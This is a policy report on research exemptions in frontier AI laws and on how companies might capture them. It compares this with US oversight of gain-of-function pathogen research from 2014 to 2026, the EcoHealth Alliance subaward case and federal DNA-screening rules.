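# Research exemptions in frontier AI rules and how to keep companies from misusing them

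## What a research exemption is and how a company can use one

A research exemption is a clause that frees some research from some or all of a law's duties. Copyright and data protection laws have long contained such clauses, and laws on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models now contain them too. These exemptions let universities, independent testers and the builders of public datasets keep working while the law binds the companies that sell the technology. But a company can benefit from an exemption that lawmakers wrote for others if it pays a university, steers its work or buys what it produces. Here, commercial capture means the use of a research exemption by or for a company that lawmakers meant to bind.

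### What the rules require and what triggers them

Lawmakers call the most capable general-purpose models "frontier" models. California passed a law on them in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. The European Union's AI Act also covers them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) summarises for companies the core requirements that the three state laws share. A large developer must publish a safety framework, which describes how it looks for dangerous abilities in its models and what it does when it finds them. It must also assess the risk of catastrophe, publish a summary when it releases a model, and report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028.

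AI companies know far more about their models than any government does, so California lets them design their own precautions and then tries to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this approach as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. The approach depends heavily on the checking, and on having people outside the companies who can do it.

Every such law needs a trigger that decides whether its duties apply. The state laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, and set the threshold at 10^26. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days of continuous running to reach it. Compute is a stand-in for ability that a developer can estimate before the model exists, though nobody thinks a model becomes dangerous at exactly 10^26 operations.

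The heaviest duties also depend on revenue. They fall only on developers that, counted together with their affiliates (companies that control them, that they control, or that share an owner with them), took in more than $500 million in the previous year. This threshold exempts small firms, and its level was a result of bargaining. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly lists the increase from $100 million to $500 million among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. The threshold does not clearly exempt universities. Large private ones in the United States take in billions of dollars a year, so one that trained a model past the compute threshold could look, on paper, like a large developer.

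Some duties apply only when a developer releases a model, meaning that it makes the model available to others. Outsiders can easily see a release, but a company can use its best system internally for months without releasing anything. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces this gap through four sets of rules. A rule that applies on release can also contain a small research exemption in its definitions. Under California's SB 53, giving a model to an outsider does not count as deploying it if the main purpose is for the outsider to help develop or evaluate it (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a public database of AI laws).

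### Why lawmakers exempt research

The plainest reason to exempt researchers is cost. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford a compliance office, a yearly audit and a fine, which in Illinois can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A professor with four doctoral students could not afford these costs and would probably drop the project.

A second argument for a research exemption is academic freedom, the freedom of scholars to choose their questions and publish what they find. Requiring researchers to file a risk assessment before sharing a model is rather like requiring a licence to publish. The argument has limits, since universities already accept prior review of experiments on human subjects and of work with dangerous pathogens.

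The public also needs tests that developers do not control, and this is the reason that bears most directly on safety. A company that alone may examine its product will also be the only source on whether the product is safe. Much of the outside work takes one of these forms:

- Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission or in good faith, to find its weaknesses. A student spends an afternoon trying to talk a shop's chatbot into revealing other customers' addresses, then tells the shop which wording succeeded.
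- A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do serious harm. Testers build a copy of a small office network, cut it off from the internet, and count how many of its computers the model manages to break into.
- An open dataset is a collection that anyone may download and use. A university group gathers a million captioned photographs of street signs from public web pages and posts them, so that others can train and check image-recognition systems.

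All this work resembles conduct that laws exist to stop. The student is extracting private data, the testers are asking a machine to hack, and the university group is copying other people's photographs. Without an exemption, careful people with legal advice would not do it.

### Four ways to draw an exemption

A status test grants an exemption based on what kind of body does the work. New York's RAISE Act uses one. The clause printed in the New York State Senate's *Section 1426* (2026) exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they engage in academic research, and it also exempts a computing consortium called Empire AI by name. An official can apply such a test with a list of accredited institutions, but the list doesn't show who paid for the work or who will get the results. Empire AI is a mixed case, since amNewYork's *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory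 Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law*, an opinion piece against the bill, praised it as a public–private partnership. A status test can also exclude groups that the public would want exempted, such as a non-profit testing group with no accreditation.

A purpose test grants an exemption based on what the work is for. The EU's AI Act has one, for systems made and used solely for scientific research and development. Such a test can cover an unaccredited non-profit and exclude a university laboratory that is really building a product. But the evidence of purpose is mostly documents that the researchers write themselves, and purposes change. A model that began as an honest experiment may look saleable a year later. Work can also have more than one purpose. Kwon and Casper give the example of an AI system that speeds up the making of its own successor, which the company describes as research but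 which also functions as ordinary operations.

An activity test depends on what people do and under which safeguards, regardless of who they are. A law might exempt anyone who tests a model on an isolated machine, reports serious flaws to the developer and passes no copy of the model to others. This approach targets the danger most directly, but it is hard to draft and enforce. The drafter must describe in advance work that changes every few months, and the inspector must be able to see that work. Kwon and Casper find the same difficulty in rules that depend on a system's function. Such rules are well targeted but rely on what companies report about themselves, while mechanical limits are easier to verify but may catch the wrong cases. An activity test also doesn't cover what happens after the activity ends. A company that follows the safeguards qualifies on the same terms as a university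 and can immediately use what it learned in a product.

Under a funding test, whether a rule applies depends on who pays for the research. Governments often attach safety conditions to their grants, but these do not apply to a laboratory funded entirely by private money. A legislator can also deny an exemption to research financed by a regulated company. That version misses support that is not a payment, such as free computing time, access to an unreleased model or a researcher on loan. It can also miss money that reaches the laboratory through a foundation.

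Real clauses mix these tests. New York's combines a test of status with a light test of purpose, because a university qualifies only for its academic research. To apply the purpose test, an official must still decide what counts as "academic" when a company pays for the research.

### Five routes of commercial capture

Below, "intermediary" means a university, non-profit or other body that a company's or funder's work passes through. The routes by which a company can use a research exemption differ in where the company becomes involved.

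1. Transfer of the result: a qualifying body makes a model, dataset or method under the exemption, and a company then licenses, buys or simply downloads it and builds a product without having met the duties that would have applied to making it.
2. Funding or steering of an intermediary: the company pays for the work, or chooses its questions, staff or equipment, so that the exempt body does what the company would otherwise have had to do under the rule.
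3. Early or exclusive access to results: the research is genuine and the body independent, but a contract lets one company see the findings before everyone else, or instead of everyone else.
4. Relabelling product work as research: the company calls its own development work research and claims the exemption directly, with no intermediary at all.
5. Payment of the evaluator: the company chooses and pays the body that tests its model, and the tester, who would like to be hired again, has a reason to ask easier questions or to report the answers gently.

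Transfer is the difficult case for lawmakers because it need not involve any wrongdoing. The research may have been genuine at the time, so inspecting the university would have revealed no warning signs. Where the duties fall on whoever trained a model, a company that acquires the finished model may have few obligations.

Relabelling commercial work as research gets easier as companies use AI to build AI. Kwon and Casper note that by 2025 Anthropic's chief executive put the share of the company's internal code written by AI at about 90%. A system that writes this code is doing commercial work while also producing material for improving the next system. An exemption drawn too narrowly would burden real experiments, as Kwon and Casper concede, but a loose one would leave a loophole that companies could exploit.

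The most familiar remedy for the conflict of interest that arises when a developer pays its evaluator comes from financial auditing. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it bans fees that depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to please the developer in the hope of being hired again next year. The Act also charges large developers a shared fee to cover the cost of administering the law. A state could pay auditors from a similar pool and assign them itself, though Illinois has not done so.

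### Sponsored research, technology transfer and lobbying

Much of what the five routes describe is lawful and common. In sponsored research, for example, a company pays a university to carry out a particular project. The contract often gives the company a first option on a licence and some weeks to read the draft paper for anything worth patenting. One ordinary agreement can therefore combine funding, some influence over the research and early access to the results.

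The United States has gone further and made the transfer of results a public policy. Until 1980 the federal government generally kept the patent rights to inventions made under its grants, and many of those patents went unused. The Bayh-Dole Act, passed that year, let universities, other non-profits and small businesses keep the rights and license them to companies, exclusively if they chose. In return, they must disclose their inventions to the funding agency, and non-profits, including universities, must share royalties with the inventors. The government keeps a free licence for its own use and can require further licences if the owner fails to put an invention to practical use.

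A company captures a research exemption when an exempt body does the work and, as a result, nobody ever owes a duty that the company would have owed had it done the work itself. Company funding or an eventual sale doesn't by itself show abuse. Bayh-Dole, for example, determines who owns an invention but doesn't exempt it from safety rules. A company that licenses a university's drug candidate needs the Food and Drug Administration's approval before selling the drug, just as it would for one from its own laboratory. A company can therefore pay for an entire university project without capturing the exemption, provided that any duties it would have owed for doing the work itself still apply before the product reaches the public.

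Regulatory capture is different from the capture of an exemption. An industry influences the people who write or enforce the rules, and the rules become weaker for everyone. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois had this in mind when he signed the state's law in July 2026 and described many in Washington as "captive to special interests", according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). Universities can take part in this kind of influence too. *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reported that technology companies and academic institutions had together spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on advertisements against New York's bill. This lobbying didn't misuse an exemption, but it weakens an assumption behind the status test, that a university's interests are naturally separate from a developer's.

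### Regulating the company instead of the model

Some of these problems come from tying the law to a model. Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, propose regulating the large companies at the frontier instead. Under their proposal, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a company's duties would cover its risky activities as a whole.

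Their case starts from the weakness of training compute as a stand-in for a model's ability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. It belonged to a new family of models that reason at length before answering. Their ability depends heavily on the computing power spent on each answer, which a training threshold doesn't count. Training compute is also hard to count, because it is unclear whether the total should include a run that failed and had to restart, or the computing that produced artificial training data. Each way of settling these questions gives a developer a way to stay just under the threshold. Using a dangerous ability as the trigger would be worse in one respect, since a developer could then avoid the law by not looking for the ability.

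Other risks come from how a company operates rather than from any single model. A company may guard a valuable algorithm badly or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore prefer banking to medicines as a comparison. A drug already shipped does not usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does next, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, so American law regulates many financial firms as whole companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past year, or plans to in the current one.

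Under a rule like that, academic work would fall outside the law without a special exemption, because no university spends anything near $1 billion a year on training general-purpose models. Nobody would have to argue about a developer's status or purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a law aimed at the biggest spenders would not cover those models, whether they come from a start-up or a university.

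The obvious way for a developer to evade an entity-based rule is to divide its research budget among several companies so that none crosses the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic before. Judges can "pierce the veil" and hold an owner responsible for a shell company's acts, and banking regulators treat firms under common control as one. They add that a sham would be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier.

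That reply is convincing for subsidiaries but much less so for universities. Tests of common control depend on who owns or directs a body, and a laboratory that gets most of its budget from one developer still answers to its university's trustees. A spending trigger helps a little, because money the company pays a university for covered research arguably still counts as the company's spending on that research, so outsourcing would not bring it below the threshold. But this settles only whether the law covers the company. Whether the company's duties extend to work done at the university depends on how the law defines the company. An anti-avoidance rule based on who controls, pays for or benefits from the work, rather than on legal form, could make that definition broad enough to include the laboratory. It would also cover much ordinary sponsored research, unless the drafters specify how much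 control, money or benefit is enough.

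## US oversight of dangerous pathogen research, 2014 to 2026

Biologists have worked under rules of this kind for much longer than AI developers have. Since 2014 the United States government has tried to control a small class of experiments in which scientists make a virus or bacterium more dangerous to study it. It mainly uses a funding test, attaching conditions to federal grants. In 2017 it added a purpose test, which excused disease surveillance and vaccine development from the strictest review. Both tests left out work that could be just as risky as the work they covered.

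Most of the laboratories in this history belong to universities and public institutes, and there is no well-documented case of a company using either gap to escape review. But a company could easily have avoided the strictest review by paying for virus research with its own money or by describing the research as vaccine development.

### The 2014 funding pause

Gain-of-function research covers any experiment that gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is routine, and virologists have used such techniques for decades (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025, *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*). The dispute is about a few experiments that could produce a germ able to start a pandemic. In 2012 two research groups made headlines with an H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, and the outcry led to a year-long halt in H5N1 research (The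 Scientist, *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*).

In October 2014 the White House went further and stopped new federal funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or help them spread among mammals by respiratory droplets. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had paid for such studies because they helped officials judge which new viruses might cause a pandemic. In a statement reproduced in CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*, NIH conceded that the risks needed more study. Greenfieldboyce (2014) reported for NPR that Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the two ferret studies, promised not to start any new projects. The White House could only ask privately funded scientists to pause.

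The pause had two exemptions. Scientists could still test natural viruses, unless they could reasonably expect the tests to make a virus more harmful or more transmissible. The head of a funding agency could also release a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. By the time the pause ended in December 2017, NIH had released 10 of the 21 projects it had stopped, five on influenza and five on MERS, according to *The New York Times*.

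There were many exceptions, but an official had to review each project and take responsibility for letting it go ahead. Work on natural viruses also lost its exemption if it was likely to produce a more dangerous virus. The next set of rules dropped that condition.

### The 2017 framework

In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, replaced the pause with a standing review procedure called the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework. It applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen was a germ likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to make them gravely ill. It counted as enhanced if someone had made it more transmissible or more virulent, meaning more able to cause disease.

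A proposal went through these steps:

1. A scientist applied for a grant, and reviewers judged the scientific merit.
2. The funding agency, usually NIH, decided whether the work could be "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen.
3. If so, the agency sent the proposal to a panel at HHS, which weighed the risks against the benefits and considered whether a safer method would do.
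4. The panel made a recommendation, and the agency decided whether to pay.

Klotz and Koblentz wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the principles were reasonable but the review process needed strengthening. Its weak point was the second step, in which an agency that had already judged a project worth funding also decided whether anyone outside the agency would examine it.

Press reports in 2021 said that only three projects had reached the panel. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) puts the number at "a handful" and says the panel let almost all the projects proceed unchanged. It also complains that the panel never saw the coronavirus experiments in Wuhan that NIH supported through a grant to the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance.

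A small count doesn't prove that the screening failed, because few experiments may be dangerous enough to need the panel. *Response to OSTP RFI on Policies for Oversight of DURC*, by Inglesby, Cicero and colleagues, called for much stricter rules but still described such work as a tiny part of microbiology. But outsiders couldn't check the screening, because HHS released almost nothing about its reviews. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that HHS write down a standard for "reasonably anticipated" and tell the public who took part in the reviews. Without a written standard, two officials could read the same proposal and disagree about whether it needed a review. Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* (2023) summarises both recommendations.

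### How a purpose label took the place of a risk assessment

The framework also exempted two kinds of work from review. A pathogen that scientists made more transmissible or more virulent during surveillance, or while developing and producing a vaccine, did not count as an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This was sensible because vaccine makers need new flu strains almost every year that grow fast enough for factory production. A review lasting several months could leave a country without a vaccine when the flu season starts.

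The exclusion was a problem because it applied before anyone had assessed the work. Suppose two laboratories plan the same change to the same flu virus, with the same chance that the new virus will spread more easily between people. The first laboratory writes in its application that it wants to understand how flu spreads, and its proposal goes to the panel. The second writes that it wants to develop a vaccine. Its virus is then by definition not an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, so its proposal does not go to the panel, even though nobody has checked whether the experiment is safer.

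The panel would have counted the vaccine in the second laboratory's favour anyway, because its job was to weigh benefits against risks and a possible vaccine is a large benefit. The exclusion gave the laboratory full credit for that benefit before anyone had estimated the risk.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the government, took up the problem in 2022. In NSABB's *Preliminary Draft Findings & Recommendations*, a working group argued that reviewers should ask whether an activity could produce a dangerous pathogen and disregard "the context in which this activity or modification is carried out". The group warned that people could read the surveillance and vaccine clauses as "blanket exclusions" and advised the government to reconsider them. It proposed a fast review for real emergencies instead of no review. By January 2023, the board's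 draft report recommended removing certain exclusions, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The working group also thought the definition of a potential pandemic pathogen was too narrow because it covered only germs likely to be highly virulent. A germ that kills only a small share of the people it infects can still overwhelm hospitals if it infects enough people.

The board objected to the wording of the exclusions, but its draft does not count the projects they had removed from review. Such a count would be hard to make because experiments outside the definition left no record of review. An AI law that exempted "defensive" research would create the same problem if developers could claim the exemption before anyone had measured what their model could do.

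### The 2024 policy

In May 2024 the White House published a replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), which was due to take effect a year later. "Dual use" research is legitimate work whose results someone could also use to do harm. The policy put research on listed germs and toxins in Category 1, which the scientist's own institution and the funding agency reviewed together. Work likely to produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen went into Category 2 and needed a further review at department level. The officials conducting that review could not report directly to the head of the agency that might fund the project.

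The policy kept the 2017 exclusions but weakened them. It listed surveillance, vaccine research and antiviral research as "not typically within scope" of Category 2, because such work does not usually produce an enhanced pathogen. Scientists had to watch for unexpected results that would bring a project back into review. The surveillance entry applied only if nobody had altered the virus to make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. The vaccine entry had no such limit, so the only safeguard was the general duty to watch for unexpected results. A project's stated purpose now created only a presumption of safety, which experimental results could overturn.

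Under a separate emergency clause, a cabinet secretary could suspend the review for all research on a named germ if the work was urgently needed and the benefits of the waiver exceeded the risks. The waiver lapsed after 180 days unless the secretary renewed it. It served much of the same purpose as the vaccine exclusion, but it required a senior official's decision and had a time limit.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long pressed for tighter control, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024) for *The New York Times*. He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted how little the government would tell the public about the risky projects. The rules were narrower than a proposal from the previous year, according to a *Science* report carried in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*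 (2024).

The people who would have had to apply the policy were less happy with it. In October 2024 Gillum and colleagues brought 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers together for two days in Nevada. Participants supported the policy's goals, but many could not tell which experiments it covered or how to explain it to scientists. One said that staff "literally don't know how to apply this". The organisers invited people through professional networks, so the group may not represent the whole profession, and nobody ever learned how the policy would have worked in practice.

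### Executive Order 14292 and the suspended projects

President Trump withdrew the 2024 policy on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect. Executive Order 14292 paused "dangerous gain-of-function" research until a new policy was ready. The new policy was due within 120 days, according to NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), but took more than fourteen months.

In June NIH (2025) announced that it would end its support for such research by foreign bodies in certain countries and suspend its support for the rest. Scientists whose projects NIH had not already identified had 13 days to report any work that met the new definition (Washington Examiner, *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*). By late July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for tuberculosis and HIV research, counted at least 22 on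 tuberculosis and cited a letter in which NIH flagged 172 more awards for possible suspension.

The tuberculosis figure is surprising because the disease spreads slowly, is treatable with antibiotics, and is caused by a bacterium that the 2024 policy had expressly left off its Category 1 list. But the order's definition included making a germ resistant to treatment. Treatment Action Group found that 12 of the suspended tuberculosis awards met that criterion, and argued that most of these studies were meant to find the genes behind resistance the bacterium already has.

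Accounts differ on how the list came about. Treatment Action Group, relying on *The Washington Post*, wrote that NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's own reviewers had judged safe. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* gives NIH's version, which is that staff had identified every project that might fall under the definition and then "inappropriately" shortened the list. According to NIH, Memoli ordered them to submit all of it. Both accounts describe a dispute over which projects need a closer look, the same step that had been weak in 2017. Under the old framework, agency staff could decide on their own to keep a project out of review. In 2025 the agency's leadership took that decision away from them, and research that specialists considered harmless stopped.

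### The July 2026 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026 and published a week later, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research instead of only reviewing it. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called this the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

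The ban covers work that aims at, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of the following, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences":

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses
- weakening immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine against it
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection
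- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that has died out

The policy has no fixed list of germs, so the ban can apply to research on any germ. A project that might lead to one of these outcomes, but doesn't clearly do so, counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. It can receive federal money only after an independent body reviews it to make sure it stays outside the ban.

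The scientist must first state in writing whether the project falls into either group. An official at the university or company certifies the application, and the funding agency looks for cases they both missed. Potential cases then go to the independent body, along with a plan for keeping the work within set limits. A single body serves the whole government. Its members' names are public, and they must have no conflicts of interest. The body should answer within 90 days.

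Funding agencies still do much of the sorting of projects and make the final decision about money, so Bhattacharya's claim in *The Wall Street Journal* that they would no longer mark their own homework is only partly true (repeated in 虎嗅网, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026, a Chinese translation of a *Science* report). The biggest change is that the independent body may each year randomly audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declare that their work is not covered. Under the 2017 framework, nobody outside the agency routinely saw the projects it chose not to send for review. The audits can catch false declarations, but the policy doesn't require the body to carry them out.

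A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can immediately lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. One scientist's violation may count against the whole institution. Funding agreements must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, so a false statement on a form could lead to a case under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

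The policy no longer has the surveillance and vaccine exclusions. It does state that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products, or of medical countermeasures against bioterrorism and biological weapons, and a vaccine company might try to use that statement as an exemption. A footnote to the definition makes this harder by treating a contribution to countermeasures as a benefit to weigh against the possible harm. Purpose is therefore now one consideration in the review and no longer grounds for exemption from it, which is close to what the advisory board had recommended.

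The ban has two other exceptions. In a declared emergency, or for work critical to national security, senior officials may request a review within 30 days if the likely benefits exceed the risks. Purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, is also exempt unless it involves a foreign body on the government's list of concern. Because this exception depends on the activity, the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make such an agent in a laboratory. The government has promised a working group to monitor research that combines biology and AI.

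### Vague wording and the work it discourages

The ban has drawn criticism even from people who wanted stricter rules. Lipsitch said its effects could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought its drafters intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" related to infectious disease. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* includes both remarks in an extract from the *Science* report.

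Whether a project is banned or can go to review depends largely on the phrase "substantial risk", which the policy does not define. It does define "significant negative societal consequences", but the examples include a surge in hospital admissions, trade losses and the release of hazardous information, so the definition excludes little. Scientists must judge whether an experiment meets these criteria before doing it. Gronvall argues that they often can't predict the result, which is why they do the experiment. They can still lose their funding if they fail to recognise and report dangerous work that nobody had anticipated.

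A cautious university lawyer would probably advise against any project that comes close to being prohibited. In CIDRAP's report *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology says he would rather the government invest in safe facilities and training than risk prohibiting research that helps detect, prevent and treat disease.

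The suspended projects are the best evidence for this worry. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept all of them paused until the agency had its own implementing rules and the review system was in place. According to the *Science* report, 40 were still suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. The report also described stopped projects that used no pathogen and studied the antibodies the body uses to fight deadly viruses.

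These suspensions happened under the 2025 order, before the new policy existed, but the policy mostly keeps the order's wording, so they give a fair idea of how officials might read it. The suspensions don't measure how many experiments researchers were deterred from proposing. In defense of enhanced review, Inglesby and colleagues, including Lipsitch, wrote in 2023 that society accepts limits on research for much smaller reasons than preventing a pandemic, such as reducing the suffering of laboratory animals. They expected most work on influenza, HIV and tuberculosis to fall clearly outside enhanced review if the government hired enough people to sort the proposals quickly and published worked examples.

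The 2017 exclusions made it too easy to avoid oversight by claiming a medical purpose, but they did protect ordinary vaccine and surveillance work from delay. The 2026 policy removed that protection without first defining which experiments are dangerous. As a result, it delays some harmless projects that a more exact definition would have excluded.

### Where the federal money stops

A funding test leaves out privately funded laboratories, and better definitions can't fix that. The Congressional Research Service contrasts the 2017 framework with the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls work on a list of especially dangerous germs and toxins regardless of who pays. In 2009, GAO urged HHS to identify one body to assess the risk from unsupervised private research, and it had to repeat the recommendation in January 2023.

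Inglesby and colleagues argued for closing the gap because the danger to the public is the same whoever funds the experiment. They pointed out that the United States already oversees privately funded research in other fields, such as experiments on human subjects.

A rule tied to federal funding can apply to individual projects or to whole institutions, and the choice affects whether it covers university research that companies pay for. Suppose a university holds $50 million in federal biology grants, and a vaccine company pays one of its professors $400,000 for a separate virus project. A rule that applies only to federally funded projects would not cover the professor's work, but a rule that applies to every project at an institution with federal grants would. NIH's older guidelines on genetically engineered material already apply to whole institutions, as Inglesby and colleagues note.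 The 2024 policy moved in the same direction. Where agencies had the legal authority, they were to require universities to confirm that they oversaw their privately funded work under the same framework.

Under the 2026 policy, an institution that receives federal life-science money must check all its research against the new definitions, whoever pays for it. Once a year, it must report any privately funded project that is dangerous, or potentially so, to its main federal funder. But the ban applies only to federally funded work. For private projects, the policy only "strongly encourages" the institution to have plans for preventing and stopping dangerous research. So the university would report the professor's experiment, the agency would keep the commercial details confidential, and the experiment could go on unless another law forbade it. The government would at least know about the experiment,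 which the 2017 framework did not ensure.

The policy doesn't even require a company laboratory with no federal funding to report. It encourages the laboratory to adopt similar safeguards and warns that failing to do so may affect its future eligibility for federal funding and contracts. A vaccine maker that hopes to sell to the government might take that warning seriously, but a firm with no such plans has little reason to.

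The best-known example of a laboratory outside the system came to light in 2023 in Reedley, California, after a code-enforcement officer noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse. The company Prestige Biotech was running an unlicensed laboratory inside. Inspectors found about a thousand mice, stocks of pregnancy and Covid-19 tests, and containers labelled with the names of infectious agents, including HIV and malaria. A House committee investigated and criticised the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for declining to test the samples. The laboratory was privately funded, so the conditions on federal research grants did not apply to it.

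Reedley is weak evidence about gain-of-function research, because nobody has shown that the company was enhancing pathogens. The company also didn't use a research exemption. But the case shows how little the government can learn about private laboratories from a funding test, since a local official found this one while checking on a building.

According to the first footnote of the 2026 policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require action by Congress. Until then, a working group of federal agencies will look at ways to manage the risks of private research. Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly introduced bills to create an independent agency to review risky projects, but according to the *Washington Examiner*, the review would take place before projects receive federal funding, so private work would remain outside it. NIH's summary of the August 2026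 draft of its next laboratory safety rules (NIH, 2026) says they would extend beyond genetic engineering to biological hazards generally. They would remain a condition of NIH awards, however, so they too would be tied to federal funding.

Gillum and colleagues report concern that rules limited to federally funded research will push risky work towards places with weaker oversight. The 2026 policy adds to the incentive to move it there, because scientists can still use private money for some experiments that they can no longer do with federal money. Nobody has yet published evidence that this is happening.

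The government has made the same choice for synthetic DNA. Laboratories order custom-made genetic material from commercial suppliers, and screening means checking each order and customer to keep dangerous sequences from the wrong people. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national screening policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal life-science funding, including through someone else's grant, must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use screening tools verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, check who its customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

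This version of the funding test can also affect people it does not bind. A supplier that wants university customers must get certified, and it may then find it simplest to screen everyone's orders, although it does not have to. A supplier that sells only to private customers can skip the expense and undercut its more careful competitors. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals remain free to buy from it.

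The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to combine two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into one law that would require every supplier of synthetic DNA to screen orders. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation for the whole market. Such a law would tie the duty to screen to the sale of synthetic DNA, instead of to the buyer's federal funding.

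## EcoHealth Alliance and the oversight of passed-on grants

The conditions on a federal grant bind the organisation that receives it, but that organisation often uses part of the grant, called a subaward, to pay another body to do some of the work. From 2014 to 2019 EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that worked on diseases emerging from wildlife, used subawards from an NIH grant to pay for coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a Chinese government laboratory. NIH set a safety limit on some of the experiments, but it could not get the records when it later tried to check whether the laboratory had crossed that limit.

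In this case, oversight through an intermediary failed. NIH had approved and funded the research, and no company was evading a rule. The case also can't establish where COVID-19 came from.

### The grant and the reports due

NIH awarded the grant, "Understanding the Risk of Bat Coronavirus Emergence", in May 2014 and renewed it in July 2019. By 2021 it had totaled $3,748,715. EcoHealth passed $598,611 of it (about 16%) to the Wuhan Institute and another $201,221 to Wuhan University's School of Public Health. These sums come from *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General.

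Each body in the chain had duties to the one above it or below it:

- EcoHealth had to review the Wuhan Institute's financial and performance reports and make sure that it corrected any problems.
- EcoHealth also owed a progress report every year to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that ran the grant. The report for the fifth year was due within 120 days of the year's end. EcoHealth also had to disclose publicly every subaward of $25,000 or more.
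- NIH had to assess the project at least once a year and follow up a late report within 30 days of its due date.

NIH had no contract with the Wuhan Institute. The grant's terms formally applied to the institute, but only EcoHealth could enforce them.

EcoHealth did supervise the Wuhan scientists. The auditors found that its staff met them in person at least 20 times between June 2014 and December 2019, and travelled to Wuhan at least once a year. From 2017, EcoHealth also assessed the risk of each organisation it paid.

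### The limit on virus growth

In May 2016, during the federal funding pause on gain-of-function research, NIAID staff read EcoHealth's latest progress report and thought the pause might cover some of the work. The project's scientists were combining parts of different coronaviruses to make hybrids, called chimeras, that resembled the SARS and MERS viruses. EcoHealth replied that the hybrids were very unlikely to cause disease. It offered to stop the work and tell NIAID if any of them grew much faster than expected.

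NIAID decided in July that the pause did not apply, and it turned the offer into a condition. If a hybrid showed growth more than 1 log (a factor of ten) above that of its parent strain, EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with these viruses and send the data to NIAID and the Wuhan Institute's biosafety committee.

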